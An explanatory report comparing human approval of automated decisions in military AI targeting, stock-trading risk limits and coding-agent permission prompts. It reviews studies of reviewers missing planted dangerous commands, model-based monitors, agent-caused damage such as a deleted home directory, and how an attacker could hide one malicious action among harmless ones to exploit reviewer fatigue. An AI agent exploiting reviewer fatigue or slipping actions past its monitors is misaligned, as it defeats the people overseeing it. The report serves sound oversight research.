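Brennan reports strong evidence that AI can protect a military's own forces. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That could easily save an aircrew, but a ten-minute check on every planned strike would not delay these warnings. The argument for fast approval is strongest when the target is about to attack, as with a launcher preparing to fire.

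Supporters also argue that the software makes targeting more accurate. The IDF says its tools reduce errors by giving analysts more relevant and up-to-date information, and CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor. Even B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is plausible because people under stress do misread good data, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

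*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early uses of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the US military introduced AI there, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. Harm may have risen for other reasons, and Maven has improved a great deal since. Still, claims that the software improves accuracy need to be backed by a comparison of civilian harm with and without it, not just a count of targets struck.

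Approving a target in a few seconds isn't a review, even if the software is accurate. If Lavender had been right 99% of the time, a check for a male voice would still have missed nearly all of its errors. The officer's approval would have made a human responsible for the strike without making it any safer. The same objection applies to doctors who sign insurance denials in seconds. An army that trusts its software this much would do better to call the strikes automatic and have the officers audit the results.

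Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, comes close to this view. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

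### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires their designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase sets no minimum time for that judgment and doesn't specify what a person must examine, so an officer who approved a target in five seconds could plausibly claim to have met the standard. Moreover, the directive governs weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets to people who then order the strikes.

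Critics pressed for changes during 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions did need an update, so the dispute over them was still open. That month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step toward legislation, but a committee vote doesn't change the directive. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

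Anthropic, whose Claude model has powered Maven's language features, tried to keep a contract term that ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court. Even if Anthropic had kept this term, people could still have approved targets within seconds, because a weapon that needs a person's click isn't fully autonomous.

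The United States and China have also made statements about human control. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the two presidents agreed to during Xi's visit to the United States in September. They agreed to a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, but the list includes nothing on human control of weapons. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi publicly urged keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

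US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the stronger claim. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

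*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Even if it were binding, this wording would permit a great deal. A strike on one house may not count as a major military action, and if an officer spends 20 seconds listening for a man's voice, a human is involved and the strike is not, strictly speaking, autonomous.

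## Stock trading: automated limits in place of human approval

A Patriot crew has at least a few seconds to approve a shot, but a stockbroker has no time to approve an order, because a trading program can place more than 1,000 of them a second. If reading an order took five seconds, a firm would need 5,000 reviewers to keep up with one such program, and every order would still reach the market five seconds late. Brokers therefore use software to check each order against limits that people set in advance.

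### Orders with no check at all

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. The broker is legally responsible for every order that carries its identifier. By 2010, some brokers were letting hedge funds and other clients use that identifier to send orders straight to an exchange, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if no software checked the orders on the way.

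The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, worried that a broker might not know what such a client was trading and would be unable to stop it. When the SEC (2010) adopted a rule against the practice, it wrote that some brokers took the client's word that it had its own controls.

Direct access could give clients more speed, lower costs and more secrecy for their strategies. Even an automatic check causes a costly delay for a firm that profits by trading microseconds ahead of its rivals. Brokers therefore had a reason to drop worthwhile checks, because a broker that insisted on them could expect to lose such clients to one that didn't, while other firms would bear part of the damage from a runaway program.

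The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. On 6 May 2010, after the SEC had proposed its rule, American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The SEC cited this as an example of how fast trouble could spread.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

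Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, took effect in 2011. Its main requirements are these:

- Before an order goes to market, automated checks must block it if it would take the client or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.
- The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, with a narrow exception for clients that are registered brokers themselves.
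- Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.
- The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule ended naked access and also covers brokers' trading with their own money. Brokers could accept it more easily because no competitor could win high-speed traders by offering to skip the checks. Nearly all the firms and investors who wrote to the SEC supported the aim, though some thought the rule too broad or too costly. Others wanted the exchanges to run the checks, so that every order on a market would get the same treatment. The SEC let exchanges add checks but kept the main responsibility with brokers.

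The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls but doesn't set specific limits, since a broker for small investors needs different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. People still have to choose the limits, test the software and decide what to do with the orders it flags. These decisions come up far less often than orders do, so firms have time to make them carefully, but Knight Capital and Citigroup still got them wrong.

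### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a limit

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its collapse on 1 August 2012 led to the SEC's first case under the rule, which had then applied for about a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market.

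The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if anyone had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

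In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router to handle small investors' orders under a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused a flag, a setting attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

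An internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, and sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't review them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending small orders. Technicians tried to fix the problem while the router was still running by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million, according to the SEC (2013) announcement of a $12 million penalty. Knight traded 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It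 lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

A $2 million cap on the account where the unexplained trades were piling up should have stopped them, but Knight had never connected the cap to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened but didn't understand what they were seeing. Their monitoring screen raised no alarm, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

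Human approval of each order would not have prevented Knight's losses, even if someone could have read 1,500 orders a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares, which is an ordinary size, and only the total was abnormal. The SEC suggested a simple check that Knight lacked, an automatic comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

Checking the software would have been cheaper still. Suppose a second technician had needed an hour, at $100, to confirm that all eight servers had the new code. The check would be worth its cost even if it prevented only one $460 million loss in four million installations.

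Knight had reviewed its controls, as the rule required. But in the initial assessment it mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, and it did not consider, then or in later reviews, what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight desk had accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

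The following March, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed the controls were compliant. Correct wording would not have made the router any safer, because the reviews behind the certificate had never covered whether it could fail.

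### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm set out to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators later investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices market behavior, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of large financial firms.

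The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. A price feed was down, so the field instead showed the number of units multiplied by minus one, −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

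At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. At one second each, reading them all would have taken nearly 12 minutes. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The trader clicked OK. By 8:56:40, a trading algorithm was working on the orders.

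One of the 711 warnings was about the size of the whole basket, which was far above a $100 million soft limit. Because the price feed was down, the warning displayed "cannot be found" instead of the size. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read this warning.

Automatic checks stopped most of the basket at various stages:

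| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes later. This gradual selling probably limited the damage more than anything a person did. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

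The people watching the system did not catch the error. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake on a different screen while checking a colleague's booking.

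### Hard blocks, soft blocks and who sets them

A hard block stops an order whatever the trader says, while a soft block is a warning the trader can override. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders without anyone having to read anything, but the soft blocks in the same window didn't stop any.

Not every block should be hard. A hard limit has to be higher than the largest trade a firm might legitimately want to make, or it will stop good business, so it misses errors below that size. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The FCA found that a limit of this kind would have prevented the whole incident, and Citigroup added one in London 11 days afterwards. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a basket entered at 50 times the right amount, or $2.9 billion, would have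 passed under the new limit too.

Soft blocks exist to catch errors of that size, but they work only if people pay attention to them, and Citigroup's traders had been learning to ignore them. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits. The trader said that traders saw it frequently because of data problems, but it turned out to be a sign of a real fault. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that in some of the firm's systems, including the one involved in 2022, nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

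The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, recommends a slower way of overriding soft blocks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that require staff to record why they released a flagged order and then have a supervisor review the reasons. This adds labor and delay only to flagged orders, so it is practical if there are few of them. Nobody would write explanations for 711 warnings, so a better window would have shown just one, that the basket was more than 4,000 times the soft limit, and would have blocked the order if it couldn't calculate the figure.

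Hard limits need attention too, because people can set them badly or leave them out of date. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share after a large price move. In March 2020 the bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 error, when Citigroup put the threshold back to 5%. On another system, traders changed a limit on order size about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval. Only 31 of those changes raised the limit, but the traders hadn't known they needed approval.

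In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff turned off some checks that duplicated earlier ones. Because of a software bug, this also disabled a separate check for repeated orders. That May, the firm generated more than a million orders from one client's instruction, at about 600 a second. The exchange, rather than Citigroup's own staff, noticed the problem. The bug had also silenced the alerts the staff relied on.

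After firms automated their limits, review eroded in how they set those limits instead of how they checked individual orders. This erosion is harder to see because a loose limit creates no backlog and gives traders no reason to complain. The PRA had warned Citigroup about its trading controls for years before the error. The PRA and the FCA eventually fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

### Making everyone wait

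A firm's own limits can't stop a panic that spreads among many firms, so exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone when prices fall too far. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Separate rules pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too quickly.

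A trader who stops to think while prices are falling may have to sell later for less. When everyone has to stop trading, nobody can get ahead during the pause, so most of the cost of stopping to think disappears. In the earlier cost calculation, the pause lowers v, the value lost per unit of delay. Proposals for shared waiting periods among AI companies rely on the same reasoning.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that pauses calm markets. During the crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. In March 2020, market-wide circuit breakers halted American stock trading four times. Nobody can observe what prices would have done without the pauses in either case.

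Pauses can also make a panic worse, because traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the mechanism. The two thresholds were so close together that traders returning from the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the market closed.

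A shared pause also depends on an authority that can stop trading on every exchange. If one exchange halted alone, much of the selling could move to another. Firms still need their own limits, too. The fall that accompanied Citigroup's error would not have reached the American 7% threshold for a pause, and an order still in a faulty program when trading stops may go out when it resumes.

### Recent findings, and agents that trade

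Supervisors still find the kinds of weakness that hurt Knight and Citigroup. FINRA lists firms that set unreasonable limits, left some order types out of their checks, or changed limits during the day without proper approval. Some had no procedure to ensure that temporary limit increases expired.

European regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". It also says that the rules for algorithmic trading apply if software chose an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a trader authorizes the order. This is sensible, because otherwise a firm could escape those rules by adding an OK button like Citigroup's.

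ESMA's non-binding briefing advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after changing its risk controls or retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended.

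AI agents have meanwhile begun placing orders for small investors. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American broker, began letting customers connect their own agents to a dedicated account, where the agents can trade shares without the customer approving each order. The agent can use only the money in that account. Customers get a notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and makes customers responsible for watching them.

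This somewhat resembles naked access, since the broker is again letting in a program it has not examined. But the Market Access Rule still requires automated checks on any order that reaches an exchange through a broker, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Those checks mainly protect the broker and the market, so an agent that steadily loses a customer's savings on small, correctly priced trades would be unlikely to trigger any of them.

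Regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a section on generative AI. The risks it identified included agents that act without human sign-off or exceed their authority, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a separate publication on agents, said that it created no new requirements and that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

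Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman to explain the agency's view of agentic trading, which they said raised "serious questions" about investor protection and accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

### Can a limit check a plan in words?

Automated limits suit stock trading because an order and the broker's worst outcome, losing more money than it has, can both be described almost entirely in numbers. Software can add up a firm's orders and compare the total with its capital without any information about why someone wants to buy. For this kind of harm, replacing people with machines was a clear improvement, because nobody could have read the orders and the realistic alternative was naked access, in which orders reach the exchange without the broker checking them.

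Even in trading, automated limits don't work for some harms. Market manipulation depends partly on the trader's intent, and a manipulative order can look just like an honest one. Firms therefore also have to audit for manipulation afterward, when they can examine the pattern of trades.

A plan written in words usually contains some numbers that software can check. Suppose an AI agent at a charity proposes to email 800 donors, apologize for a billing error and offer refunds. A program can confirm that all 800 people are on the donor list and that the refunds total less than $5,000. Those checks don't show whether the billing error happened or whether the apology would expose the charity to a lawsuit. If the error never happened, a limit on refunds would not reduce the harm of telling 800 people that it did.

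Two lessons from Knight apply to AI-generated plans. Limits should cover the total of an agent's actions, because each action may look harmless by itself. Software should also compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and stop the agent if, for example, it starts emailing 8,000 people instead of 800. But this comparison won't stop an agent that faithfully carries out a bad plan.

Another option is to restrict the agent so that the most it can lose is a known sum, as Robinhood does by giving it a separate account. This works for money, but it is much harder for an agent that writes to customers, changes software or handles medical records, where a single permitted action can do serious harm. Someone has to read and judge those plans, which brings back the labor and delay that limits had removed. A second AI model could review them faster, but its judgment may be wrong, whereas anyone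 can check whether an order exceeds a $4 billion limit.

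## Repeated approvals: how coding-agent users stop checking

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and can run commands, edit files and install packages on the user's computer. No numerical limit separates harmful actions from harmless ones, because the same command may delete scratch files in one folder and a year's work in another. The makers of coding agents therefore had users review the agents' actions. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped by default to ask for approval before running commands or modifying files, as the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

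The agent shows a command and waits for the user to approve it, refuse it, or approve it and ask not to see similar requests again. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many of the commands that users are asked to approve are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked the agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. Short commands can be even harder to judge. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code is in that file, but the prompt shows none of it.

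When a coding agent asks for approval, it stops working until the user answers. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that having to respond every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

Reading every prompt carefully is also expensive because few prompts are dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes a minute. A developer then spends about 33 hours reading for every dangerous command that comes up. At $80 an hour, that costs roughly $2,700, and the developer may still fail to recognize the command.

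### Single prompts and whole plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company thought a rate this high suggested that many users were clicking by reflex, but the rate alone isn't enough to show that. If one command in 2,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.95% of prompts. On that assumption, nearly all the commands that users refused were harmless.

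Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This is encouraging for open agencies, because it suggests that people read plans and are willing to send them back. But it doesn't show that reviewing plans helps them catch more danger, because Anthropic doesn't say why users rejected the plans, and many probably just wanted something different.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with a survey of 203 developers about why they intervened in an agent's work. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% chose risky or destructive commands. Developers can often see quickly that a plan solves the wrong problem, but they have to work out what a command will do.

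A sound plan can also lead to a disastrous command. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". A plan to delete the file would have been correct, but "~" is also shorthand for the user's home directory. The agent didn't mark it as a literal file name, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

Some products, including the coding agent Devin, ask users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This saves users many clicks and gives them more context than a one-line command does. Testing its safety would require planting dangerous steps in plans and counting how many people noticed them.

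The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking an agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

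### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code reviewers didn't reliably check the agent's actions closely.

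Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more freely. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports, but they give little reason to expect that warning people will make them read the prompts.

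### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether coding-agent users would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

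The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so they were a poor backup as well as a poor first check.

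Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failure, since testers missed about 83% even early on.

The catch rate for working developers may well differ from 13.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and one dangerous command per session is probably far more than most developers see.

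The study also offers limited evidence about fatigue because each session had only one planted command and so gave a single yes-or-no result. The drop from 17% to 5% compares different sessions rather than tracking one person's attention over time. People who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The results also leave out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

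Still, these problems don't easily explain such a large difference. If developers on their own projects were four times as alert as the testers, they would catch 54%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's, he also notes that auto mode would have let 11% of the commands through.

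Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

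Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would do this well. But it didn't test people who see only a few approval prompts a week, and those people may read each prompt more closely.

### Why people miss rare dangers

People fail in a similar way when they search images for something that is seldom there. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and their real targets are even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research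 in medical image perception*.

People who expect to find nothing may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

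Either could happen to a developer who has just approved 60 harmless commands. But unlike a screener, who searches a picture for a known kind of object, a developer has to work out what a command will do, which is hard even with full attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. Such misses may explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly early on.

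The developer is also usually busy with something else, and Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they have other tasks. A permission prompt interrupts a project the developer wants to finish, and clicking yes is the quickest way back to it. The same pressure leads to automation bias, because the agent has already proposed an answer and disagreeing takes more effort than accepting it.

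Doctors get a similar stream of warnings from medical software, and researchers have studied how workload and repeated alerts make them less responsive. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest monitoring agent users for the same sign of fatigue, a falling rate of disagreement. A falling rate could also mean that the agent has improved, so the rate needs to be checked against known errors.

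### When asking more often lets more harm through

If attention runs out, each unnecessary prompt uses up some that a dangerous command may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a program called a guard, which scores the risk of each action and sends those above a threshold to a person. The rest go ahead automatically. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

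r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope·max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions the person has reviewed and C is the number they can review before tiring. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, at 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

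Suppose there are 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. The 40 actions the guard rates riskiest include nine of the ten, spread evenly through the queue. If the guard sends only those 40 to the reviewer, the reviewer's average reliability is 94%, so the reviewer catches about 8.5 dangerous actions and about 1.5 get through. If the guard sends all 100, the reviewer also sees the tenth dangerous action, but the 60 extra reviews lower average reliability to about 56%, so about 4.4 get through.

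Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, which he had labeled by hand and chosen to be difficult:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Harm let through at that share | Harm let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

"Harm" here is the share of dangerous actions that go ahead. Harm is high partly because the guard was bad at judging these cases.

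The result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan says that it follows from the assumed fatigue. It also depends on the guard picking out dangerous actions better than chance. If the guard in the hypothetical example had chosen its 40 actions at random, they would have included four of the dangerous ones on average. The reviewer would then have caught about 3.8, fewer than the 5.6 caught by a tired reviewer who saw everything.

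A larger problem is that Turan's model seems to overestimate reviewers, judging by Anthropic's experiment. The model's reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and never catches less than 20% of them, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in their sessions. Suppose the reviewer in the example caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. About 8.5 of the ten would get through if the reviewer saw 40 actions, and 8.9 if the reviewer saw all 100. Asking for approval less often would save a lot of time but prevent very little harm, because the reviewer would miss most dangerous actions from the start.

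In a second simulation, reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. The paper concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

In Turan's model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

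### Helping people pay attention

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the skills that supervision needs, and that developers and employers should design the work around human attention. They propose measures of six kinds:

- Friction: reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on.
- Fewer, better decisions: software checks whatever needs no judgment, and related actions reach the reviewer as one batch.
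- Monitoring: the organization tracks review times and disagreement, plants known errors and audits past decisions.
- Training: staff practice doing the work without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is failing.
- Scheduling: reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- Roles: reviewers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving and don't have output targets that punish careful checking.

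The paper argues for a package of measures but doesn't test it. Some of the measures would also be hard to keep up under pressure. Friction slows every approval, and a developer who finds it annoying can often turn the prompts off. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Separating roles works in a company with a review team, but a developer working alone is both the person who wants the task finished and the only reviewer.

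Visual search research gives another reason to doubt simple friction, because people who are slowed down may not use the extra time to look. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to stop people missing targets more often when they are rare. It reports that neither making people wait before answering nor showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at eliminated the extra misses.

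Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. They argue that people won't adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent takes actions, and because agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, since tired users don't read them closely and may trust the agent more because of them. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that well-aligned AI would make supervision unnecessary, and that companies often train models on human approval. A model trained on the approvals of tired reviewers could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

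Reducing the number of decisions is the most promising of the six, because it saves time as well as attention. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which does this by holding an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user sees which files changed instead of guessing from the command. Access to sensitive files still needs approval beforehand, because nobody can undo a password leak.

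In tests of the system on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual success rate with fewer interruptions. But the tests don't show how often a person would spot the damage in a final list of changes.

### Planting known dangers

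Airports have long planted fake threats to keep screeners alert. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener afterward that the threat was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of these fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

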